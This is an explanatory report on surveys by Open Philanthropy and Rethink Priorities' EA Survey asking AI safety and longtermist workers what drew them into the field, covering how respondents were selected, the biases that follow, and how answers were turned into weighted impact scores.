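# Surveys of AI safety workers on what brought them into the field

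## What these surveys ask, and who runs them

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Some people in the field study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, which is called alignment research. Others test systems for dangerous abilities, write policy, or run the organizations that train and pay the rest. Several surveys have asked these people how they entered the field.

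The most detailed of these surveys came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. It funds courses, student groups, workshops, conferences and career advice, hoping that more capable people will end up working on the risks it worries about. To learn which of these efforts work, it surveyed people already working on those risks. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, the opening post on the 2020 survey, describes the goal as better-informed grants. Before the survey, Rose thought it plausible that a small number of efforts had done more than a hundred times as much for these people as the rest. The answers didn't support this. If they had, the funder could perhaps have stopped funding most of these efforts and lost little.

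Asya, a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, says the team gave over $150 million in 2025, and she cites the 2020 and 2023 surveys as evidence that deliberate efforts change people's careers. "Capacity-building" is the funder's term for what most people in the area call field-building, which means bringing people into a field and helping them become useful there.

### Why the early surveys cover more than AI safety

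Neither of Open Philanthropy's surveys went to AI safety workers alone, and the reason lies in the ideas that brought many of them in.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, and a set of ideas, about using money and careers to do as much good as possible. Many people in the movement hold a view called longtermism, which says that improving the long-run future is among the most important things anyone can do, because most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet. Longtermists have reason to worry about catastrophes that could cut that future short, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can control. The rationalist community grew up largely online, among people who wanted to reason better, and some of its best-known writers were warning about AI long before most of the public had heard the argument.

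By 2020 these circles overlapped so much that Open Philanthropy coined a single label for them, "EA/EA-adjacent ideas". The survey defined it as a cluster of ideas from the previous 10 to 15 years about spending a substantial part of one's resources on doing good, thinking hard about how to do it, and paying attention to the scale of the consequences. The label covered longtermism, work on global catastrophic risks, and the part of rationalist thinking that deals with improving the world, but not John Stuart Mill and other early utilitarians.

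The survey defined the work itself just as loosely. "Longtermist priority work" meant whatever the staff of the funder's longtermist arm saw as high priority, which in practice was mostly AI risk, biosecurity, and building up the EA and rationalist communities. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, sorted the respondents by the work they seemed likely to aim for, with separate groups for technical AI work, AI policy and other AI jobs. The sorting was rough, since Rose had to make a judgment call on each of the about 15% of respondents who had clear interest or experience in two or more areas, and a large "unsure" group remained, partly because many respondents were young.

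That breadth suited a funder whose grants went to longtermist work as a whole. A student group might send one member into biosecurity and another to an AI company, and the funder wanted to count both. It makes the 2020 findings less useful to anyone who cares only about AI safety, because an influence could appear important across all respondents without having moved many people into AI work. The 2023 survey was probably closer to AI safety, since Asya lists employees of AI labs and staff of technical and policy organizations in AI among its respondents, and says the team now focuses mostly on AI. But it still covered global catastrophic risk in general.

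### The main surveys

The other recurring source is the EA Survey, which covers the effective altruism movement as a whole. A team from two small groups, .impact and Charity Science, launched it in May 2014. In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford, Reese and colleagues analyzed the answers of 813 people who described themselves, however loosely, as effective altruists. Of those, 579 said they supported work on poverty and 332 said they supported work on risks from AI, so this was not a survey of AI safety workers, though some of them surely took it. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, now runs the survey. The posts collected on the EA Forum's reference page *Effective Altruism Survey* come from eight editions, although people call the survey annual: 2014, 2015, each year from 2017 to 2020, 2022 and 2024.

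| Survey | Who ran it | Respondents | Who could take it | What it asked about careers and involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 survey | Open Philanthropy | 217 | Invited people, mostly doing or considering longtermist priority work | "Origin story"; first contact with the ideas; four factors that most raised expected impact; ratings of 34 named influences |
| 2023 survey | Open Philanthropy | 329 | People doing, or fairly likely to do, work on global catastrophic risks | Four most important influences on the respondent's career, without a list, among other prompts |
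| EA Survey, 2014 to 2024 | .impact and Charity Science at first, now Rethink Priorities | 813 in 2014; 2,078 in 2024 | Anyone engaged with effective altruism, even loosely | First contact; what helped the respondent get involved; in later editions, what helped them have an impact |

Smaller surveys have gone to alignment researchers alone.

The two main surveys take very different amounts of time. Open Philanthropy told people in 2020 to expect two hours, and Rose guesses that the typical respondent spent closer to three. Rethink Priorities' *Please Take the 2020 EA Survey* (2020) estimated about 20 minutes for the main section of the EA Survey, and Rethink Priorities (2024) had cut that to around 10. Three hours gives respondents time to write out their life story and question it, while ten minutes is only enough to tick boxes. Open Philanthropy therefore has detailed answers from a few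 hundred selected people, while the EA Survey has less detailed answers from a couple of thousand and has been repeated over a decade.

The organizers also have a stake in the answers. Leaders of 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and other organizations on the 2020 list gave feedback on the design of the survey that would rate them. Open Philanthropy put itself on the list too, and its staff could see who had written each response. It advises readers to ignore its own ranking more or less entirely. The Centre for Effective Altruism asked for some of the questions in the 2020 EA Survey, donated a $500 prize, and received the individual responses, with names, of everyone who did not opt out. Some of this involvement surely helped, since the people who run programs know which ones belong on a list. But it also gave respondents who might later want a grant or a job a reason to answer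 favorably.

Outsiders can do little to check for that. Open Philanthropy published only some of its results, to protect respondents' privacy and to avoid ranking organizations in public. Rethink Priorities stopped releasing an anonymized dataset in 2020. Its staff argued that they had to anonymize the data so heavily that nobody could reproduce many of the analyses from it anyway, and offered to consider requests for additional analyses.

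### The names that recur

A handful of organizations and authors turn up again and again in the results.

- 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to do good with their working lives, through a website, a podcast and one-to-one conversations.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the EA Global conferences and supports local and university groups.
- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research center at Oxford that studied large-scale risks to humanity. The university closed it in April 2024.
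- MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that took up the alignment problem well before the large AI companies did.
- CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, built its name on workshops that teach techniques for clearer thinking.
- LessWrong is the rationalist community's main online forum.
- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded FHI and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machines far more capable than people.
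- Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and started LessWrong. His long run of essays on reasoning, the Sequences, and his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* both reached readers who had no prior interest in AI.
- Peter Singer, also a philosopher, argued in 1972 that people in rich countries have a duty to help distant strangers much as they would a child drowning in front of them.

80,000 Hours and CEA are still going, and Asya counts both among the capacity-building team's largest grantees.

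These names overlap. Bostrom's readers were often also FHI's audience, and Yudkowsky's readers were often LessWrong's. MIRI and CFAR ran some programs jointly, and when a respondent named one of these, Open Philanthropy split the credit evenly between the two organizations. The use of CEA's name has also changed. The American charity listed in Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report* (2024) as Effective Ventures Foundation USA was formerly Centre for Effective Altruism USA, and its British sister charity had ties to FHI and sometimes made grants to its affiliates. Open Philanthropy funded several of these organizations, and Rose could not tell how far respondents who credited Open Philanthropy were really crediting the things it funded.

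### Three different questions

"What brought you into AI safety?" can mean at least three things: where you first heard of these ideas, what got you involved, or what most increased the good you can expect to do. The surveys ask versions of all three, and one person can truthfully give a different answer to each.

Ryan co-leads MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. Asya includes his history in a summary that the AI model Claude drafted. He read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel and LessWrong in high school, but did not expect powerful AI any time soon until he encountered the idea again through effective altruism around 2020. He helped organize an EA group at the University of Queensland while doing a physics doctorate. He had done some climate activism and modeled nuclear winter before *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival,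 turned him toward AI risk. He then took an introductory course, took part in the MATS pilot, and attended a workshop in Berkeley where he met many of his future colleagues.

He first encountered the field through the novel and the forum. Asked what got him involved, he could reasonably name the student group or Ord's book. Asked about impact, he might name the MATS pilot, the workshop, or someone he met along the way. A funder who asked only about first contact would conclude that it should fund more fan fiction, because it would not learn about the later influences.

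In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked people to describe in their own words how they first learned about effective altruism (EA) or EA-adjacent ideas, and how old they were at the time. In the EA Survey, people pick a single source from a list. Both questions are about effective altruism or related ideas and don't mention AI, so someone who heard of the movement in a lecture on poverty, and of AI risk from a colleague four years later, should report the lecture. *A taxonomy of EA origin stories* points out, in discussing answers to an early EA Survey, that some people who first heard the term from a friend were convinced by that friend, while others already held the ideas and only learned the name for them.

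Questions about what got people involved are vaguer than questions about first contact. Open Philanthropy asked for an "origin story" of a paragraph or two on how the respondent came to pursue, or consider pursuing, longtermist priority work. The early EA Survey asked which factors were important in getting people into effective altruism or "altering your actions in its direction", though a person may change where they donate without joining anything. The answers differ from those on first contact. In 2014 only 39 of the 813 had first heard of effective altruism from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, but 267 said GiveWell had helped get them more involved. Part of that gap comes from the format, since respondents could name only one first contact but as many later influences as they liked. Hurford and colleagues warn that this makes the two tables hard to compare.

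The question about impact is the most demanding. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked people to list whatever had significantly raised their expected positive impact on the world since they became teenagers. The comparison was with the "default outcome" for peers of similar ability and background, such as siblings or classmates, so going to university would not count if everyone around them went too. Respondents then picked the four factors that had mattered most. After that, they saw the list of 34 organizations, writings and discussion platforms and said how much each had helped or hindered them. They therefore answered the open question before any reminder of what the funder was interested in, and some named things like a supportive family.

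Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* used a quicker question, asking respondents to choose up to three factors that had the largest influence on their personal ability to have a positive impact. A companion question asked what had harmed their involvement in EA, which is not the same as their impact. One respondent pointed out that if an organization persuades you that you would do more good by being less involved, you should tick it on both questions. In the 2024 edition, the positive question covered only the previous twelve months, so for anyone who joined earlier, it measures what has helped them recently rather than what first drew them in.

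Open Philanthropy's wording seems to have shifted between its two surveys. Respondents in 2020 named what had most increased their expected impact, while those in 2023, as Asya describes it, named the influences most important to their current career trajectories. The same answer will often fit both. But a workshop that moved a biosecurity researcher into AI safety would belong on the 2023 list even if she would have done as much good in biosecurity.

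## Who is asked, and who is left out

Only people whom Open Philanthropy selected and emailed could take its 2020 survey. The way it selected them limits what their answers can show about how people enter AI safety.

### How Open Philanthropy chose its respondents

Rose and Claire Zabel, who led the funder's grantmaking in this area, first looked for well-connected advisers in each field whose judgment of others they trusted, and asked them to recommend names. The fields included technical AI safety research, applied AI work, biosecurity, emerging technologies, "s-risks" (risks of suffering on an enormous scale), and community building among effective altruists and rationalists.

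The advisers had four criteria to go by:

1. The person did longtermist priority work, or was interested in doing it.
2. Open Philanthropy or its advisers thought the person's career had high expected value, i.e. that it would do a lot of good on average across the ways it might turn out.
3. The person was "recent", meaning that this opinion of their career had formed or risen substantially since mid-2017.
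4. The person knew EA ideas and communities well enough, or had a close enough tie to the funder or to someone in the community, that a long list of questions about them wouldn't seem weird.

"High expected value" is vague, so Open Philanthropy gave the advisers two tests. The first was whether the adviser would personally spend at least a few hours a year to give the person a substantial but not exceptional amount of help. The second was whether, if magic were about to bar the person from the field forever, the adviser would give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to prevent it. Putting a dollar value on losing someone should discourage advisers from naming every bright student they have met. But their answers depend on what they think their second-favorite organization would do with the money, and a biosecurity researcher and a workshop organizer may have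 very different ideas about that. Open Philanthropy expected advisers to apply the standard unevenly and acknowledges a lot of noise in who got onto the list.

Zabel then adjusted the list, using her own judgment and the opinions of other advisers and staff. A few people were included without meeting all four criteria. 80,000 Hours and CFAR also used the questionnaire to study people they thought they might have influenced, but Open Philanthropy kept those answers out of its results. Including them would have let two of the organizations under study choose some of the respondents.

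Invitations went to 242 people, where possible from someone they already knew, and offered $200 that they could keep or give to charity. About 90% of them (217) completed the survey, a high rate for one that took two or three hours. Rose expects that people who felt more a part of the EA community were more willing to respond and that extremely busy people found it harder. Rose saw no strong pattern among the 25 who didn't respond, apart from a hint that people on the fringes of the funder's social network were less likely to reply.

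The 25 people who were invited but didn't respond can't change the results much. If 40% of respondents credited a program, the figure for everyone invited would be between 36%, if none of the 25 would have credited it, and 46%, if all of them would have. The people who never got an email are a much larger source of uncertainty.

### Who answered

Rose's groups for AI work included forecasters and various employees of AI labs. Rose also had groups for broader policy work, building the EA and rationalist communities, and theoretical research on which problems deserve priority. Another research group consisted mostly of people associated with FHI or Open Philanthropy itself. Some people in the large "unsure" group might never do longtermist work.

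Many of the respondents had elite academic backgrounds. Among them, 39% held a doctorate or were working toward one, and 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, based on a list Rose made by averaging two published rankings. Adding Berkeley, the largest change to the list that Rose thought plausible, would have raised the figure only to 66%. For undergraduate degrees alone the figure was 44%, about three times the roughly 15% in the 2019 EA Survey, an open survey of the same movement. The difference came from the advisers' choices or the kinds of people they happened to know.

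The two groups look much more alike in what they studied. Among Open Philanthropy's respondents, 68% had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with between 60% and 70% in the EA Survey. Rose also noticed that 7% of the Open Philanthropy respondents' undergraduate degrees came from MIT and 8% each from Oxford and Cambridge, although MIT had well under half as many undergraduates as either. In the EA Survey, Oxford and Cambridge were much further ahead of MIT. Rose suspected that the selection of respondents, the funder's circle of acquaintances or the focus on longtermism explained the difference, but couldn't say how.

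To compare how involved people were in effective altruism, Open Philanthropy copied a question word for word from the 2020 EA Survey. On its five-point scale, someone at level 3 might subscribe to the 80,000 Hours podcast or go to a local group's events, and someone at level 5 might help lead a group or work for an EA organization. The average in the EA Survey was 3.4. Open Philanthropy's respondents were much more engaged, partly because familiarity with the community was one of the ways to qualify for the survey. This makes it less surprising that they often credit EA organizations, since people who work in a community have usually encountered its institutions and many have good reason to be grateful to them.

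### Why the survey looks further back than intended

Open Philanthropy used the recency rule because it wanted to compare organizations' recent work. Learning that a lecture series in 2011 was excellent does little to help a grantmaker decide whom to fund in 2021. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if respondents had come to the advisers' attention since mid-2017, whatever influenced them had probably done so in the same period.

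This didn't work because the rule's cutoff date applied to the advisers' opinion, not to the influence. A student could read *Superintelligence* in 2014, join a local group in 2015, finish her doctorate in 2018 and then write a paper that an adviser admires. She would meet the rule even though nearly everything that led her to the work happened before the cutoff.

There seem to have been many people like her. On average, respondents said they first heard of EA or EA-adjacent ideas in 2015, about five years before they took the survey. Rose estimates that after first hearing of the ideas, people often take two to four years to become involved in a way that might lead an adviser to recommend them. There are no clean data on when the influences took place, but Open Philanthropy thinks most fell between 2015 and 2018, which would make them eight to eleven years old in 2026.

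David Moss, who works on the EA Survey at Rethink Priorities, commented that his data would have predicted the delay. Only about 25% of EA Survey respondents at the highest engagement level had joined the movement after 2017. The figure was 20% among employees of EA organizations, who he thought might resemble Open Philanthropy's targets more closely. If people take years to become prominent, a survey that selects for prominence will mostly find people who joined years ago.

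Moss's figures fit that account, but they don't measure how long any one person takes. Early joiners could also look more engaged because the less engaged among them have left, or because the movement attracted a different sort of person in its early years. Following the same people over time would help separate these explanations. Under all of them, few of the people advisers would think to name are recent arrivals, so it hardly matters for reading the 2020 results which one is right.

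The delay puts new programs at a disadvantage. A course that began in 2019 could have changed a dozen careers by the autumn of 2020 without any adviser hearing of the people involved. The recency rule also left out people whom the advisers already rated highly by mid-2017, and early members who had done nothing since to raise the advisers' opinion of them. An organization whose best years came before 2015 would therefore look weaker than it was. Comparing two programs on these results is fair only if they were reaching people at around the same time.

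### The EA Survey's open door

Anyone who finds the link can take the EA Survey. *EA Survey 2018 Series* (Whetstone and Hurford, 2018) describes a month of publicity through mailing lists, forums, social networks, personal contacts, and emails to people who had taken earlier editions. The EA Newsletter brought in 1,228 people, the EA Forum 441, links shared by friends 426, and LessWrong's own link 22. The survey reached 3,537 people in total, and its staff then removed 315 who had not said they were effective altruists.

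The mix of channels changes from one edition to the next. In 2020 the largest source was 80,000 Hours, with 465 respondents, followed by the EA Forum with 407 and local groups with 313, according to Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*. In 2022 the Forum was well ahead, with 1,033 of 3,566 respondents. Moss attributes much of this to timing, since many people follow both the Forum and the newsletter and take the survey through whichever link they see first.

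The number of respondents also varied from year to year. It was about 2,500 in 2019, 2,166 in 2020, about 3,500 in 2022 and 2,078 in 2024. These figures don't measure the size of the movement, because nobody knows what share of its members answer.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* estimates the share of people it reached by comparing its respondents with groups of roughly known size. In an informal poll of staff at CEA, 80,000 Hours and an Oxford research institute, 11 out of 28 said they had taken the survey. Among the survey's respondents, 613 said they were members of the EA Forum, which had about 1,522 active accounts, and 907 belonged to local groups, whose organizers reported a total of 2,124 regular attendees. All three comparisons put the share at around 40%. The survey had 926 respondents at levels 4 and 5 of the engagement scale, so if it reached 40% of such people, there were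 about 2,315 of them worldwide.

The estimate for less engaged people is based on guesses about what share of them the survey reached. If it reached 30% of those at level 3, there were about 2,400 of them, and if it reached 10%, there were more than 7,300. Rethink Priorities estimated that there were about 6,500 active members, with a 90% interval from roughly 4,700 to 10,000. A year later, its staff estimated that 35% of highly engaged people had responded. That alone would account for most of the fall in the total from 2019 to 2020, but the number of highly engaged respondents rose slightly, to 933.

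A response rate of 40% would be tolerable if the people who answered resembled those who didn't, but there is no way to check. Pollsters who know that young men answer half as often as everyone else can count each young man twice, but they need a census or an election result to know how many young men there should be, and effective altruism has no census. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes the survey as a mixture of convenience sampling, which takes whoever is easy to reach, and snowball sampling, in which respondents recruit one another. Snowball sampling favors people with many connections, because they have more acquaintances who might send them the link.

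A random sample of the public wouldn't avoid the problem either. In an American survey of 6,000 people, Moss and his colleagues found about 150 who plausibly knew what effective altruism was. Only one to three of them seemed to be really engaged with it.

To see how much the answers vary with who responds, Rethink Priorities compared people who had reached the 2020 survey through different channels. The share who rated a long-term cause, such as risks from AI, at least as highly as any other was 57% among those from the EA Forum and 50% among those from 80,000 Hours. It was 46% among those from LessWrong and a related Reddit forum, and 25% among the 37 who came from Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. The mix of causes that respondents favor therefore depends on who circulates the survey link, though the largest channels differ only modestly.

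Respondents who didn't want an invitation to the next survey averaged 3.0 on the engagement scale, while those who agreed to that invitation and to further surveys averaged 3.7. If non-respondents resemble the reluctant respondents, as seems likely, the survey misses many people with a looser connection to the movement. Moss also knew of some senior figures who worried that their answers would identify them, so the survey may miss some highly engaged people too.

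### People in the field whom the surveys miss

Open Philanthropy's survey tended to miss newcomers because its advisers had seldom heard of them. People can take the EA Survey as soon as they join the community, and an unusually large number of its 2020 respondents had joined that year. It is therefore the better source on what is reaching people now. But most of these newcomers are a long way from a job in AI safety, and some will never want one, so the EA Survey can't replace a survey of people already working in the field.

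Open Philanthropy expected to have missed many people with valuable careers, some because they had done good work for years where none of its advisers happened to see it, and some because it or its advisers had misjudged them. It asked people not to treat the lack of an invitation as a judgment of their careers. The EA Survey could reach some of these missed people, if they followed the websites where it was shared.

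Both methods are weakest on people who came to AI safety without passing through effective altruism, such as a civil servant put in charge of AI policy by his minister, or an engineer who began studying the reliability of machine-learning systems because her own models kept failing. Even if an adviser knew the engineer and thought highly of her, she could fail the familiarity rule, because two hours of questions about EA groups and Peter Singer would have baffled her. The rule didn't shut out everyone of this kind, since someone in the community with a close tie to her could have passed on the invitation. The EA Survey would exclude her more directly. She probably wouldn't see the link, since, as *EA Survey 2019 Series* notes, the survey leans toward subscribers to media associated with effective altruism. If she did see it and truthfully said that she was not an effective altruist, the staff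 would remove her answers, as they did for those 315 people in 2018.

Neither survey can show how many engineers like her work in AI safety. A field that was half effective altruists and half such engineers would produce much the same results as one with hardly any of them, which makes it hard to tell from the surveys what brings people into the field.

### How a network ends up crediting itself

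Selecting respondents through acquaintances can also change the ranking of influences, even if every respondent answers honestly. Suppose that 100 people entered the field because of a fellowship in Berkeley, and another 100 because of a machine-learning course at a university where no adviser has links. The fellows go to the same conferences as the advisers and work in the same buildings, so the advisers know 60 of them but only 15 of the students. In a survey of these 75 people, 80% would credit the fellowship and 20% the course, although each brought 100 people into the field.

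The numbers are invented, but the ingredients were all present in 2020. Open Philanthropy chose its advisers partly for being well networked, and some of them worked at organizations on the survey's list, which Rose acknowledges as a potential source of bias. Six of the 217 respondents worked at Open Philanthropy or had close ties to it. Many programs in the area exist partly to introduce newcomers to established people, so a program that is good at introductions will get more of its alumni onto the advisers' lists, whether or not it is any better at changing careers. (Introductions can be valuable in themselves, of course. But a person who did equally good work without them should count just as much, and she is the one most likely to be missing.)

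The EA Survey has a similar problem, and its staff could measure part of it. The survey asks people what got them involved in effective altruism, and many of them reach it through a link from 80,000 Hours. In one edition, 50.7% of respondents named 80,000 Hours. When the staff excluded everyone who had come through its link, the figure fell to 45%, which still placed it among the most important influences. Moss regards excluding all of those people as a "wild over-correction", because anyone whom 80,000 Hours has influenced is more likely to read its emails and follow its link. The link therefore probably inflated the figure by less than six percentage points. This check doesn't account for people who never saw a link to the survey from any source.

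Open Philanthropy could run a similar check on the 2020 survey by leaving out everyone whom an adviser from a listed organization had nominated and seeing whether that organization's standing fell.

In reply to some of these concerns, Open Philanthropy argues that the high response rate tightly limits any bias from people who declined. It also argues that promising, fairly recent entrants to longtermist priority work who were influenced by EA-adjacent ideas are so rare that its respondents make up a substantial fraction of them. Moss agreed that the survey seemed to have sampled a very large proportion of a small population. He added that 200 people who each rate ten things provide 2,000 data points, so comparisons between influences can be more precise than the number of respondents suggests.

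The EA Survey's estimates make the claim about size believable. Rethink Priorities used the same 40% reasoning to estimate that in 2019 there were about 1,140 people worldwide at the highest level of engagement and about 505 employees of EA organizations. Open Philanthropy was looking for a somewhat different group, but if that group had only a few hundred people, 217 is a large share of it.

How much the high response rate helps depends on whom the survey is meant to describe. If the population is people already influenced by EA-adjacent ideas, the engineer with the unreliable models was never part of it, and the survey may have come close to a full count. Even that is hard to be sure of, because the funder learned who belonged mainly by asking the same advisers, and it expected to have missed many people who were doing valuable work. If the population is everyone who works on AI safety,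 the high response rate doesn't help. Inviting twice as many people through the same advisers would have made the figures more precise but would still have left the engineer out.

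## How an answer becomes a score

Respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey gave life stories, listed names and ticked boxes. To compare influences as varied as a podcast, a student group, a philosopher and a conference, Open Philanthropy turned these answers into numbers in four ways. The four methods ranked the influences somewhat differently.

| Measure | What respondents did | Did they see a list first? | What the measure leaves out |
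|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top-factor listings | Named the four things that had most raised their expected impact | No | Moderate effects |
| Share of respondents mentioning an item | Wrote freely about everything that had mattered | No | How much each thing mattered |
| Share of impact points | Rated 34 named influences from "hindered a lot" to "helped a lot" | Yes | Nearly everything outside the list |
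| Share of top-influence listings | Named the three influences that had helped most | Yes | Moderate effects, and nearly everything outside the list |

### Answers given without a list

Open Philanthropy had respondents brainstorm before choosing their top four factors. It asked what had mattered between ages 11 and 19, what had mattered since, which people had affected them in person, and whether anything else belonged on the list. It told them to include anything they were unsure about, and not to worry yet about whether something else would have had the same effect.

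An item's score is the number of times respondents listed it, divided by the total number of listings, which was 867. Four listings per respondent would have made 868, but some respondents named fewer than four, and about 20 people who tested early versions of the survey could name five.

Counting the listings took judgment because people answered in their own words. Some answers, such as "Finding 80K online" and "80,000 Hours," were easy to group. But if a respondent credited 80,000 Hours' coaching, Open Philanthropy generally gave half a listing to 80,000 Hours and half to the coach. If someone named two books in one answer, each book got half. Open Philanthropy also split credit evenly between MIRI and CFAR for programs they ran jointly, as CFAR's Anna Salamon recommended. Such rules can affect comparisons between organizations, because one that helps people through a named adviser may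 lose half its credit to the adviser, while one that helps them through a website keeps all of it.

About 62% of the listings went to things that Open Philanthropy didn't count individually, such as "EA community" or a supportive family, and about 12% went to specific people. The remaining 26% or so, roughly 225 listings, went to the 34 named influences, which is fewer than seven each on average. Open Philanthropy rounded the published scores to the nearest 0.2 percentage points, which is less than two listings.

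Including families and temperaments in the total makes every score small, but it means that a program's share of the listings gives some idea of how much it mattered compared with everything else in respondents' lives. A share of only the credit given to EA organizations could be large even if none of them had mattered much. However, the scores miss moderate effects. If a program was the fifth most important factor for everyone who was allowed to name only four, none of those people would list it.

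To catch such programs, Open Philanthropy also counted how many respondents mentioned each item anywhere in the brainstorm. Rose read every response and tagged the mentions by hand. These counts gave more data than the lists of four, and because respondents could mention any number of things, naming one item no longer meant leaving out another.

A mention counts the same whether the respondent writes that a book changed her career or that she once found it encouraging. Even a complaint about the book would count, though complaints were probably rare because the question asked what had increased her impact. A famous book that many respondents enjoyed could therefore score higher than an obscure fellowship that turned a few respondents into researchers.

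### Ratings of the named influences

Respondents saw the table of 34 influences only after the brainstorm. For each one, they could say that it had helped them to have a positive impact (slightly helped, helped, or helped a lot) or that it had hindered them to one of the same three degrees. They could also report a neutral effect or no significant interaction.

Open Philanthropy turned these answers into "impact points":

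- "slightly helped" was worth 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10;
- "slightly hindered" was worth −1, "hindered" −3 and "hindered a lot" −10.

Respondents could tick more than one answer for the same influence, since a workshop, for example, might teach someone a great deal and also burn her out. Open Philanthropy averaged the scores of the ticked answers, so someone who ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped" contributed (−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1 point.

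To get an influence's weighted share, Open Philanthropy multiplied each respondent's rating by a number standing for the value of that respondent's career, added up the results, and divided by the same total for all influences, including any that respondents had written in themselves. In symbols, if *w*ᵣ is respondent *r*'s weight and *v*ᵣᵢ is the value of *r*'s rating of influence *i*, then

share of *i* = Σᵣ *w*ᵣ*v*ᵣᵢ ÷ Σⱼ Σᵣ *w*ᵣ*v*ᵣⱼ

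where *j* runs over all the influences. Setting every weight to 1 gives the unweighted share.

Of the four measures, only impact points subtract harm from help, which is possible because both are on one scale. The 2020 EA Survey had separate questions about help and harm, and Rethink Priorities warns that the answers don't give an overall balance, partly because one question was about impact and the other about involvement. In Open Philanthropy's survey, however, the subtraction made little difference, because less than 10% of the points were negative for all but a few influences.

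Open Philanthropy chose the weights 1, 3 and 10, and acknowledges that other choices could be reasonable. On this scale, ten people slightly helped by a podcast count as much as one person helped a lot. If "helped a lot" means that the podcast led someone to leave accounting for AI research, a weight of 10 may be far too low.

The scale also limits how uneven the results can look. A respondent who believes one mentor program did a thousand times as much for her as an online forum can record a ratio of at most 10 to 1 if both helped. Totals can differ by more, because some influences reached many more people, and the best-scoring influences got about 40 times as many points as the worst. But Open Philanthropy's finding that no small group of efforts did more than a hundred times as much as the rest partly reflects this limit. The lists of top factors and influences don't remove the limit,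 because each listing counts once however large the effect was.

Respondents could use "helped a lot" and "hindered a lot" no more than three times each. This stopped enthusiastic people from giving ten points to everything, but there was no limit on "helped". Someone who gave three influences the top rating and ticked "helped" for the other 31 would give 123 points, while someone who ticked one "helped a lot" and nothing else would give 10. The first person may have had more help or may just be more generous with praise, and the totals don't show which.

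In a separate analysis of local groups, Rose raised or lowered the ratings given by 8 of the 155 respondents who had dealt with a group, based on what they had written elsewhere. In one case Rose lowered the rating by a step, from 3 points to 1, because the respondent's own account gave the group only a minor role. These changes may have corrected careless answers, but some scores for individual groups now reflect Rose's view of what mattered to a respondent, and another reader might have left the ratings alone.

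After rating every influence in the table, respondents named the three that had helped them most. They could also write in something that wasn't listed, but write-ins made up only 6% of the answers. Open Philanthropy counted these answers and split credit for them the same way it had for the top factors. The result resembles impact points with only the largest effects counted. Relative to writings and discussion platforms, organizations did about ten percentage points better on this measure than on impact points or top factors, and Open Philanthropy doesn't know why.

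### How much each respondent counts

Each of the four measures has an unweighted version, in which all respondents count equally, and a weighted version, in which some count many times as much as others.

The funder reasoned that helping someone who will do enormous good is worth more than giving the same help to someone who will do a little. So it gave each respondent a weight for the expected altruistic value of their career, judged from a longtermist perspective. Two people with a weight of 50 were supposed to represent as much value together as one person with a weight of 100.

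Neither Rose nor Zabel knew enough about all the fields to set these numbers, so they asked the Committee for Effective Altruism Support and a few other internal advisers. According to Open Philanthropy, staff took basic career information and plans from the survey responses and collected comments from advisers who knew the respondents. One adviser then gave each of the 217 people a weight, usually with little information. Other advisers entered their own numbers where they disagreed, and anyone could revise a number after discussion. Staff then converted the advisers' numbers to a common scale and averaged them. Most people's final weights were below 100, and a few were far above it.

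Open Philanthropy lets only the project's staff and the advisers who helped set the weights see them. It felt that ranking people's careers this way was "weird and risky", and worried, for instance, that respondents would feel awkward. To avoid ranking its own staff and close associates, it gave all six of them the same weight.

People who had done longtermist work for longer tended to get higher weights. They had more time to do something impressive, while the advisers knew less about newcomers and tended to assume they would turn out closer to average. If a course mostly reached people who were still students in 2020, its weighted score would be lower even if those students later did outstanding work. Recent programs are already at a disadvantage because people take time to get onto the list, and the weights add to that disadvantage.

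A job can also raise a person's weight and add to the employer's score. OpenAI did much better on the weighted measures because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that working there had increased their expected impact. Their answers may be accurate, but if advisers gave someone a high weight partly because OpenAI had hired her, OpenAI's score partly reflects the advisers' good opinion of OpenAI.

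Open Philanthropy considers the weighted results more informative for readers who care about effects on the world and trust its judgment of careers. But it also says it would now give some people meaningfully different weights. A reader who doesn't share its views on which work matters has little reason to prefer the weighted results.

Weighting changed some results more than others. Rose found that people who had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics made up 68% of respondents but held 75% of the weight, while the share who had studied at a top-15 university barely changed. Of the impact points that went to local groups, the ten highest-scoring groups had 63% before weighting and 73% after.

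As a check, Open Philanthropy reran its analysis without the roughly 30% of respondents whose weight was 25 or less, who were mostly the people it knew least about. The main results didn't change much. That is reassuring for the unweighted scores, but it was to be expected for the weighted ones, because people with such low weights could hardly have affected the totals. A mistake about one of the few people with very large weights could distort the weighted scores much more. The best check for that is to compare the weighted and unweighted scores, which differed moderately.

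### A small example

An invented example with three respondents, weighted 100, 20 and 10, shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The respondent with a weight of 100 says program A "helped a lot", and the other two have never had any contact with it. All three say program B "helped". In the brainstorm, each respondent mentions whatever helped them.

| Measure | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
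| Unweighted impact points | 10 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | A, narrowly |
| Weighted impact points | 100 × 10 = 1,000 | (100 + 20 + 10) × 3 = 390 | A, by a wide margin |
| Respondents mentioning it | 1 | 3 | B |

A has 53% of the unweighted points and 72% of the weighted points, even though B reached three times as many people. The respondents' answers are the same in every row, and only the way they are scored changes.

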